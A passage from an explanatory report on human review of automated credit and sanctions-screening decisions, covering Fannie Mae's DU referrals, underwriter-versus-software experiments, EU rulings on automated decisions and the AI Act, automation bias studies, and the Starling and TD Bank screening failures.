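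Out of Scope is a failure trigger, as when a phone's model doesn't support a request. Refer with Caution is more unusual because DU uses it to refer the riskiest cases and leaves the refusal to the lender. Under Chow's rule, software would refuse those cases itself and refer the doubtful ones in the middle. DU's referral fails closed, because the lender can't sell the loan to Fannie Mae as a DU loan if no underwriter takes up the case.

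### What an underwriter may do with a referral

Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) sets out what the lender should do:

1. Check that the application states the borrower's income, assets and debts correctly.
2. Look for relevant information that DU did not have.
3. Correct the application if necessary and submit it again.
4. Check the credit report for errors.
5. Find out whether special circumstances, such as an illness, explain any serious credit problems.

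Much of this work is correcting the software's inputs and running it again. A dishonest lender could abuse this by changing figures until the result improves. According to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, DU issues a warning after an unusually high number of resubmissions, but the warning doesn't change the recommendation.

If the result is still Refer with Caution, the lender may underwrite the loan manually, provided Fannie Mae accepts manual underwriting for that type of loan. Manual underwriting has stricter limits. The table combines Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (November 2026) and *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025). Some types of loan have different limits.

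| Limit | Through DU | Manual underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum credit score | None | 620 for fixed-rate loans, 640 for adjustable-rate loans |
| Maximum share of income spent on debts | 50% | 36%, or up to 45% with a high enough credit score and savings |

Suppose a borrower earns $6,000 a month and would spend $2,880, or 48% of it, on the new mortgage and other debts. DU could approve this loan if the rest of the application were strong. If DU refers it, an underwriter can't approve it under the standard manual rules, even after finding a convincing explanation for the borrower's late payments, because those rules cap debt payments at 45% of income.

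The underwriter therefore has more information than the software but less freedom. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* reports that Fannie Mae dropped DU's own minimum credit score of 620 for new cases from 16 November 2025, which widened the gap in freedom. Fannie Mae's *B3-1-01, Comprehensive Risk Assessment* (2025) recommends DU to lenders who want a "more precise or definitive recommendation", which suggests Fannie Mae trusts the software more than the underwriter.

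Manual approval also exposes the lender to more risk. Lenders make promises about the quality of the loans they sell, and a loan with a Refer with Caution result does not qualify for Fannie Mae's limited waiver of some of those promises. This gives an unsure underwriter a reason to refuse the loan.

### What a phone could do

An applicant's phone could prepare much of the file, but it couldn't replace DU. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists inputs from the credit report, such as late payments and credit card use, and other inputs such as savings, property type and deposit size. The applicant can supply some of these other inputs, but the credit history has to come from credit agencies. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* requires a report that merges the files of three agencies.

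| Task | Could a phone do it? |
|---|---|
| Read payslips, tax returns and bank statements | Yes |
| Notice a missing page or an out-of-date document | Yes |
| Estimate the share of income spent on debts | Provisionally, from the applicant's documents |
| Assess the full credit history | No, it needs the merged credit report |
| Confirm income and savings | No, the lender needs independent evidence |
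| Make the final risk estimate | No, it needs all of the above |

A reading error could matter as much as a bad risk model. If the phone misread a monthly income of $6,000 as $8,000, the borrower's debts would appear to take up 36% of income instead of 48%. The phone should ask the applicant to confirm any figure it reads with low confidence. The lender still has to verify the figure, because the applicant controls the phone and could have edited the document.

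Checking that a loan application is complete is probably the best use of the phone, since it can flag a missing page while the applicant still has the papers at hand. This doesn't require estimating the applicant's risk of default.

### Car loans assigned at random

Fannie Mae's rules assume that an underwriter can add something to the software's judgement. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) compared underwriters with software at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. The lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly assigned each application to the system or a human underwriter. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans.

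The loans that people underwrote had an average profit rate of 26.4%. The software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of about 10%. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower, and their interest rate was 0.44 points higher.

These figures are averages per loan, so they don't show which method earned more in total. If the software had made 10% fewer loans of the same size, its total profit would have been about the same as the underwriters', despite its higher profit rate.

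The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that human underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did worse than the software on risky and complex ones. This finding counts against referring the hardest cases to people.

Underwriters' pay may explain part of the gap. The lender had stricter terms for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter could make a more attractive offer just below that limit. Human-underwritten loans just below the limit went to riskier borrowers and carried lower interest rates. After three years, the software's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower.

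*Rise of the Machines* (Indarte, 2021), a commentary with the same title as the study, reports that underwriters earned an average of 41 dollars per contract, plus a quarterly payment based on how their loans performed. Indarte asks whether complex loans are harder for people to judge or just easier to manipulate. If manipulation is the cause, a lender could improve its underwriters' decisions by changing how it pays them.

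### Suppliers who could adjust the model

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 companies that sold goods to other businesses on credit, where people corrected a model instead of competing with it. The companies subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider for moving that limit up or down. These companies were instructed to use it to apply their own expertise and private information. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among them than in the control group.

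The gain came almost entirely from privately owned customers with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with social media accounts. A bank could apply this finding by referring applications with little data to a person, instead of all those with high predicted risk.

The suppliers made larger adjustments upwards than downwards, so their private information seems to have helped most in finding good customers that the model undervalued. One customer, for example, had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been generous from the start. No credit file would contain that message, although a promise to pay is weak evidence.

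The suppliers did worse on late payments where many of them competed for the same customer. They may have accepted that risk to win business, since their sales orders also rose more than the control group's. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), the published version, describes the slider's effects in its abstract as more pronounced in competitive markets.

Companies in the control group could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and the slider only made it easier, so the experiment doesn't compare a model with and without people. The two-month period was also short, and the main outcome was a payment that had become up to 30 days late, which may never turn into a loss. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses.

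### Why the experiments disagree

Both experiments assigned people at random, so the conflict is unlikely to come from one group having easier cases. The most important difference is probably the information people had. A supplier talks to its customers and sees their orders, while the car lender's underwriters judged applications that arrived through thousands of dealerships.

Jansen and colleagues count a loan as complex if its default is hard to predict. This can happen because a useful fact is missing, which a person may be able to find. It can also happen because the future is uncertain, such as when a borrower may lose a job next year, and then a review adds little.

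The incentives differed too. The car underwriters earned money for each contract, so a bad loan could still benefit them. A supplier loses its own money when a customer doesn't pay, though its sales staff may have different incentives.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found both effects at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers made decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they used more "soft" information, which is hard to record on a form, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

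According to the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, people at the lender decided alone from 2016 to 2020, AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have decided with AI advice since then. The lender's return to human decisions suggests that it saw a benefit, but economic conditions also differed between the periods, so simply comparing profits would be misleading.

In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). This supports asking reviewers to look for a specific weakness in the recommendation rather than just to confirm it.

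### Overrides and race

Letting people override software also gives them a chance to discriminate. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined nearly 9 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through DU or one of two similar programs, none of which uses race or neighbourhood. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants.

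The researchers measured how much of the difference remained when they compared similar applications. The table shows the gap with White applicants in percentage points.

| Comparison | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Same recommendation and similar credit score, debts, deposit and other details | 2.0 | 1.0 |

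Removing human judgement would have done little to reduce the overall gap between Black and White applicants, which would still have been about 9 points if lenders had followed the software. The software uses credit scores and debts rather than race, and these differ between the groups partly because of past discrimination.

Unequal treatment could explain at most the remaining 1 to 2 points in this comparison, and Bhutta and colleagues think it explains less. Lenders see details that the researchers couldn't, such as savings, and many lenders set stricter standards than the software does. The unexplained gaps for minority applicants were largest among the lenders that were strictest with White applicants, and close to zero among the least strict.

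The stricter lenders' government-backed loans also performed better, which suggests that their standards reduced risk. Some overrides may still have been unfair. Lenders often attributed the additional denials to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, and the researchers found evidence that minority borrowers received worse service. Applicants who get less help with the paperwork are more likely to submit incomplete applications. A phone that checked every applicant's documents in the same way might help.

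This study examined whether lenders treated similar applicants alike, so it doesn't contradict either of the experiments. An underwriter can treat applicants fairly but predict defaults badly, and accurate predictions on average don't rule out worse treatment of one group.

### Nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so it can't directly check whether its refusals were right. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it affects all of these studies. Visa's stand-in model avoids it by predicting the issuer's decision instead of the outcome.

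Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender 500 euros and a default costs it 5,000. Lending is profitable if the chance of default is below 500/5,500, or about 9.1%. Of 1,000 applications, the software approves 800 and refers 200 to an underwriter, who approves 50. Four of those 50 borrowers default, a rate of 8%, so the underwriter's approvals make a small profit.

The underwriter refused the other 150 applicants, so the lender's records don't show how many of them would have defaulted. A default rate of 40% would justify the refusals, while a rate of 5% would mean the underwriter turned away good business.

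The problem gets worse when the lender trains its next model on these records. If the old model rejected nearly everyone with irregular income, the new one has few examples of such people repaying loans and may keep rejecting them for years without producing any evidence of a mistake.

The lender could break this cycle by approving 20 of the 150 refused applicants at random. If 6 of those 20 defaulted, the estimated default rate for all 150 would be 30%. With so few loans, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%, but even 12% is above 9.1%, so the refusals were probably right.

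Getting that answer would cost the lender 6 × 5,000 − 14 × 500 = 23,000 euros. It could also harm the six borrowers, who would have a default on their records. Smaller loans would reduce both the loss and the harm, though people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one. The random online checks by payment terminals are much cheaper, because the issuer can give its decision without anyone losing money.

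**Random assignment** is a gentler method, because it doesn't require approving anyone whom an underwriter has refused. Suppose two teams each receive 100,000 applications at random:

| Team | Approved | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80,000 | 3,200 | 4% |
| Lenient | 90,000 | 4,500 | 5% |

Both teams' overall default rates are below 9.1%, but the lenient team's 10,000 additional approvals led to 1,300 additional defaults, a rate of 13%. The lender would therefore earn more if that team became stricter. This calculation assumes that the lenient team would also approve everyone the strict team approves, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also provides no information about the applicants both teams refuse.

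The car-loan experiment used random assignment, but only about 7% of its applications became loans, and Indarte notes that the ideal data would include the rejected applicants. Similarly, when a regular customer's purchases stopped, Costello and colleagues couldn't tell whether the supplier had refused credit or the customer had simply bought nothing.

### When the whole population changes

A lender also needs triggers based on its applicants as a group. An anomaly score can flag one strange application, but it may miss a gradual change in the mix of applications when each one looks ordinary. For example, a lender that starts advertising to students will receive many more applications with short credit histories.

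The usual measure of such a change in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides scores into bands, then compares each band's share of recent applications with its share when the lender built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Suppose a model originally placed half of the applicants in a low-score band and half in a high-score band. The split is now 70/30:

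- Low scores: (0.7 − 0.5) × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2 × 0.336 = 0.067
- High scores: (0.3 − 0.5) × ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.2 × −0.511 = 0.102

The PSI is 0.067 + 0.102, or about 0.17. If nothing had changed, it would be 0.

Analysts conventionally treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change that deserves a closer look, and above 0.25 as a major change, though some use 0.2 as the upper cut-off. These rules of thumb have no clear connection to a lender's losses, and they ignore the number of applications. With ten equal bands and only 100 recent applications, chance alone produces a PSI of roughly 0.1. With a million applications, a shift from 50/50 to 60/40 is certainly real, but its PSI is only 0.04.

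The index also doesn't show the direction of a change. A shift from 50/50 to 30/70 gives the same 0.17, even though the lender now has more applicants with high scores. The index can also miss a more dangerous change, where applicants look the same as before but are less likely to repay. For example, if a large local employer is about to close, its workers' payslips and credit files may still look good.

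The PSI's main advantage is speed, because a lender can calculate it every day, while defaults may take a year or more to appear. It therefore works best as a reason to investigate, with cut-offs the lender has tested on its own past data.

People may be most useful during a sudden change. Khoei, who studies car lending, points out that some lenders still rely mainly on human underwriters despite the evidence that automation is more profitable. One possible reason is that a person can respond to a shock like the COVID-19 pandemic before any model has data on it. The car-loan experiment's average results don't rule this out, because underwriters could do worse in normal years and still prevent large losses in a crisis.

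But a lender can't refer every applicant when the PSI crosses a cut-off, because its underwriters would soon have a backlog like that of the Brazilian analysts. The lender would do better to refer only the bands that have grown most, and to lower the limits on the loans that the software may approve without review.

A phone can't detect this kind of change by itself, because it has data on only one applicant. It could send the lender the applicant's score band without the underlying documents, and the lender's server could count the applicants in each band and calculate the PSI. The server could then send every phone a new threshold for referring cases.

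## The SCHUFA ruling and what counts as a human decision

The loan studies treated a decision as human if an underwriter made the final choice. EU law can treat the same decision as automated if the lender relies heavily on a credit score. The leading cases involve scores that credit agencies calculate on servers, but the rule doesn't depend on where the software runs, so it can also cover a score calculated on a phone.

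### A refused loan in Germany

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and that its customers made the lending decisions.

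OQ complained to the state of Hesse's data protection authority, lost, and took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

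The judges checked three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. They read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. It must be solely automated. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. It must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee who merely confirms the score doesn't change that, because the agency has already made the decision.

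The judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank couldn't do so because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

### When automated decisions are allowed

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the customer never objects. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer;
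- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the customer has given explicit consent.

A company that relies on the contract or consent must at least let the customer give their view, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The CJEU requires the same minimum from any national law that authorises such decisions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law qualified, because the law regulated how credit scores were used but not how they were produced.

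To rely on the contract exception, a lender would probably have to show that automation is necessary to offer the loan, not just cheaper than paying an underwriter.

### A clerk who approves the phone's score

Suppose a lender's app calculates a credit score on the applicant's phone and sends only that score to a clerk, who clicks "approve" or "refuse". The lender might call this a human decision even though the clerk has nothing else to judge.

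The SCHUFA reasoning doesn't fit this case perfectly, because part of it concerned the gap between two companies, and here one lender controls both steps. But the result is likely to be the same. European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that token human involvement doesn't count, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. If another company calculates the score, the ruling may apply to that company directly. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores.

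The CJEU set no percentage for "draws strongly". If 200 applicants score below the lender's cut-off and the clerk refuses 196 of them, a court might well call that "almost all". Still, a 98% agreement rate doesn't prove that the clerk is careless, since most of the 196 may be bad risks. The lender could test the clerk by slipping in 50 files in which the software has misread the applicant's income. A clerk who catches only 10 of them is mostly accepting the software's scores.

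Keeping data on the phone protects the applicant's privacy but makes a proper review impossible. As a compromise, the phone could send only the score when the applicant passes, and ask permission to send the payslips and bank statements when the applicant doesn't. The clerk could then look for the misread income, and most successful applicants would keep their documents private.

### What the lender has to explain

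In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the consumer-law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the GDPR requires. The CJEU then had to decide what such information must contain.

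The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the February 2025 judgment, says the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may help.

For example, suppose a score starts at 300, gains 1 point for every 10 euros of monthly income and loses 40 for each missed payment. An applicant needs 450 points. Someone with an income of 2,000 euros and two missed payments scores 300 + 200 − 80 = 420. A useful explanation would be that one fewer missed payment, or an income of 2,300 euros, would have been enough. The applicant can then check whether both missed payments happened.

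A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

For an on-device model, this means the lender has to keep records. If the app updates its model every week, the lender has to know which version scored the applicant and what inputs it used. The phone could store both and show the explanation itself, but the lender would need a copy in case the customer lost the phone or deleted the app.

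### Credit and fraud under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies systems by their purpose. Software that scores individuals' creditworthiness is "high-risk", even if it only supports a person's decision. Adding a clerk to a loan decision may take it outside Article 22, but the model is still high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain where the category ends. The table applies them to tasks a phone might do.

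| Task | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Score a person for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes |
| Explain the application form, or show how answers affect the chance of approval | No, unless it is part of the credit assessment |
| Detect a forged payslip or identity card | No, if detecting fraud is the main purpose |
| Look for money laundering | No, unless the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Set an interest rate using another system's score | No |
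| Score a company | No, the category covers only individuals |

The document checks that suit a phone best are therefore mostly outside the high-risk category. But a model that looks for forged payslips and also estimates whether the applicant will repay would probably be high-risk, so a lender should be careful about combining tasks.

The fraud exemption applies only to the AI Act, so Article 22 of the GDPR can still cover a fraud model. Blocking one coffee purchase is presumably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but locking a customer out of their only bank account could be. The GDPR does mention fraud prevention as a purpose for which EU or national law may authorise automated decisions.

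*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the duties for high-risk credit systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national supervision weren't ready. A private lender's system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. This rewards lenders for launching a model before the deadline and then changing it as little as possible, which is a poor incentive when applicants' circumstances keep changing.

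Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, but they don't have to approve every loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall results. A lender could probably satisfy Article 14 with a person "on the loop", but it would still need an exception to Article 22 for its automated refusals.

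### Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general prohibition with rules that let lenders automate significant decisions, with stricter limits if they use specially protected data such as health records. Lenders must inform the customer and offer the chance to comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision by the clerk who only sees a score would probably count as solely automated in Britain too.

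American law puts more weight on reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to get them, whether a person or a program made the decision. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Federal law gives the applicant no general right to have a person review the decision.

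In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by competent people with enough independence and influence to get changes made. This kind of review can find a fault that affects thousands of applicants but that a clerk looking at one file at a time would easily miss.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

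All these safeguards assume that people will notice when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Article 14 mentions it by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large test of oversight with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe three steps:

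1. In Germany and Italy, 528 members of the public played the applicants. In the lending task, each borrowed experimental money worth 4.30 euros, tripled it in an imaginary project and chose how much to repay. In the hiring task, they added up numbers for five minutes.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men. They also favoured Germans, though less strongly. The "fair" models did not use either detail.
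3. 1,411 banking and personnel professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave them advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

| Advice | Effect of gender on choices | Effect of nationality on choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
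| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a model's advice, rather than automation bias.

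The generic model still turned a preference for women into a preference for men. A weak influence on each choice can add up to a clear pattern over thousands of them, and no single reviewer would notice it.

The researchers rightly conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but the experiment had no group in which the models decided alone. Since the generic models strongly favoured men and the professionals followed them only weakly, the professionals probably removed some of the models' discrimination but also most of their accuracy. The task also left out much of what a real underwriter uses, such as documents and a conversation with the applicant.

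In follow-up interviews, the professionals generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends monitoring the combined human and AI decisions for bias instead of testing only the model.

Other experiments have found that people trust software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A lender that lets clerks accept a score with one click but makes them write a paragraph to reject it should expect them to correct fewer wrong scores.

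It is less clear how much automation bias matters for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The other four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it.

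Expertise may not prevent AI recommendations from changing how much evidence people require. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who saw AI recommendations required less evidence before giving a positive answer. Experts were better than novices at telling cases apart, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

A shift like this can be expensive even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose an underwriter reviews 100 applicants who would repay and 100 who would default. Working alone, the underwriter wrongly refuses 10 of the first group and wrongly approves 10 of the second. With a recommendation on the screen, the underwriter wrongly refuses 5 and wrongly approves 15. Accuracy is 90% in both cases, but if a lost customer costs 500 euros and a default costs 5,000, the total cost of the mistakes rises from 55,000 to 77,500 euros.

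### Should a person review every refusal?

The case for mandatory review rests on more than accuracy. *Better together* links human oversight to non-discrimination, accountability and empathy. An applicant who fell behind on payments during an illness can explain that to a person, who can be held to account for ignoring it. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Some errors are also easy for a person to spot. If the Austrian customer's score was as good as the blog reports, anyone who compared it with the refusal should have seen that something was wrong.

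The objection to human review is that it can change who gets the blame without changing the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person may remain responsible for the final decision while the system changes their attention, confidence and sense of responsibility. The Joint Research Centre's experiment showed that reviewers also bring their own biases. The car-loan underwriters did worse than software on the complex cases that lenders are most likely to send them.

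Time pressure makes the problem worse. A clerk who has to approve 300 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. If the clerk handled only the 15 in which the applicant contests a refusal or the software has too little data, there would be half an hour for each, enough to read the documents and phone the applicant.

The evidence favours those fewer, longer reviews, though no experiment here compares the two arrangements directly. The reviewer would need information that the model didn't have and real freedom to disagree with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends telling reviewers clearly that they may override the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. A bank can easily neglect the last point by rewarding clerks for the number of files they close, which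 gives them an incentive to agree with the software.

Reviewing only contested refusals would miss people who don't know their rights or don't expect a complaint to help. The lender could also review a random sample of uncontested refusals, and hide the score until the reviewer has formed a first opinion. If reviewers reversed these as often as contested refusals, the lender would know it was wrongly turning away people who never complained.

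## Starling Bank's sanctions screening and failures that raise no alert

A reviewer can only correct the cases that software sends them. For five and a half years, a fault at Starling, a British bank, meant that its software checked customers against only about 1% of the people on the UK's sanctions list. The bank had staff to review alerts, but in the last seven months of that period the software raised none about individual customers.

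### How a name check works

Governments publish lists of people and organisations whose money banks must freeze. Banks use software to compare the names of customers and payees with these lists, and an analyst reviews the likely matches. A listed person may use another spelling, so the software looks for similar names as well as identical ones.

One common measure of similarity is the edit distance, the number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0% and 100%. Suppose a list contains the invented name Abd al-Rahman Salim, which has 16 letters:

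| Name at the bank | Who it is | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abd al-Rahman Salim | The listed person | 0 | 100% |
| Abdurrahman Selim | The listed person, in a Turkish spelling | 3 | 81% |
| Abd al-Rahman Halim | A stranger | 1 | 94% |

With a threshold of 85%, the software would miss the Turkish spelling of the listed person's name and flag Halim, who is unrelated. A threshold of 80% would catch the Turkish spelling but also flag more unrelated people. No threshold can catch that spelling without flagging Halim too, so an analyst has to clear Halim by checking the date of birth.

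Huyut (2026) measured the problem in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* with synthetic customers based on the real UK and EU lists. With a threshold of 85 on a similar scale, the software found every listed person whose name matched exactly, but only 69% of the 200 whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings. The other 62 would never have reached an analyst.

Language models are better at such comparisons, but much slower. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) tested them on the names and addresses of organisations. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alerts than the best conventional method and found 11% more true matches. Each comparison took 0.45 seconds, so checking one name against 3,000 others in turn would take more than 20 minutes.

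Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade. Conventional software decides pairs that are identical or score above 98 or below 45, and a language model judges the rest. This cut the average time to 0.25 seconds with almost no change in accuracy, though they chose the two limits using the same data on which they measured accuracy. They also left out people's names, whose spelling varies more between alphabets. If a listed person's name scored below 45, the language model would never check it.

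### Starling screened against 39 of 3,088 people

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling in September 2024. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives the sequence:

1. From 20 July 2017, a configuration error limited the customer check to listed people with UK citizenship or residency. That was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.
2. In March 2021, the FCA told Starling that it was screening only against people with known links to the UK, contrary to the bank's own policy.
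3. In January 2023, Starling's compliance staff began a full review of the system. On 30 January they found that it had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022.
4. In February, Starling corrected the error and screened all 3.5 million active customers again. This produced about 48,000 alerts.

At least one sanctioned person had opened an account. Starling had also been checking payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and it had not screened all its international payments. When it rechecked about 4 million past payments, it got 795,712 alerts and found several potential sanctions breaches.

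Starling had no record of ever testing the system, and its managers received no reports on the number of alerts. The FCA's 2021 letter could have led them to the error almost two years earlier, but at the time Starling accepted the risk of screening so narrowly.

The fine was £28.96 million, reduced from £40.96 million because Starling settled early. The fine also covers a separate breach, in which Starling opened 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to, so it doesn't show what the screening error alone would have cost.

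### TD Bank left 92% of transactions unmonitored

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had a similar gap in its checks for money laundering. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true in its 2024 guilty plea, the bank's automated system did not screen most cheques or any domestic transfers through the network that American banks use for wages and bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, 92% of transactions, worth 18.3 trillion dollars, went unscreened.

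According to the Department of Justice, three money-laundering networks moved more than 670 million dollars through TD Bank, one of them with the help of five employees. The bank agreed to pay 1.8 billion dollars in penalties.

Both banks' systems ran on servers, and no machine-learning model caused either failure. Starling's software had a configuration error, while TD Bank deliberately excluded whole categories of transactions from its fixed rules. TD Bank employees repeatedly proposed including those transactions, but managers wanted to keep costs flat.

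TD Bank also had rules that ran but could rarely raise an alert. In 2020 it added payments made with Zelle, an American payment app, to two rules designed for larger bank transfers. They flagged customers who received more than 10,000 dollars or sent more than 9,000 within five days. But the bank capped a customer's Zelle payments at 10,000 dollars over 30 days, so a launderer could easily stay below both limits.

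### Checks that would have exposed the faults

The simplest test is to enter a listed person as a customer and see whether an alert reaches an analyst. If Starling had picked one name at random from the full list, it would have had a 98.7% chance (3,049 in 3,088) of exposing the error. The choice has to be random because a tester who used only British names might have picked some of the 39 that worked.

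The FCA now tests banks in this way. According to UK Finance, a trade association, firms run a synthetic set of names through their own screening systems. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that 90% of the alerts identified the right party when names matched exactly, and 75% when the spelling differed slightly. It is unclear whether names that raised no alert count as failures in these figures.

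Some names produced no alert for reasons unrelated to their spelling. Several systems skipped one-word names or names containing digits, and very long names exceeded a character limit. In other systems, a title such as "Dr" could push the score below the threshold. A good test set therefore needs examples of each kind, as well as random names.

A bank can also count the records it has checked. Starling's count would have been 39 instead of 3,088 if it had counted the names the software compared. A count of the names loaded might have looked normal, because the error affected the matching. TD Bank could have compared the number of transactions monitored with the number processed. The FCA describes another bank where a faulty connection between two internal systems left some transactions unscreened for a long time. A daily count should have revealed the gap.

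Starling's system went seven months without raising an alert, which an alarm on the number of alerts would have caught. If a system averages three alerts a week, arriving at random times, the chance of a week with none is e⁻³, or about 5%. The chance of two such weeks in a row is about 0.25%, which is low enough to justify an investigation.

An alarm based only on Starling's past alert numbers might have missed the error in the early years, because the error was there from the start and a low number would have looked normal. The bank needed an outside benchmark, and a similar bank's alert rate could have served as a rough one. After the correction, Starling's screening produced about 14 alerts per 1,000 customers.

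Confirmed matches are too rare to be a useful check on whether screening works. The FCA found that 95% of firms with automated or repeat screening had identified no customers on a sanctions list since 2022. A working system can therefore go years without a confirmed match, but it should still produce false alerts.

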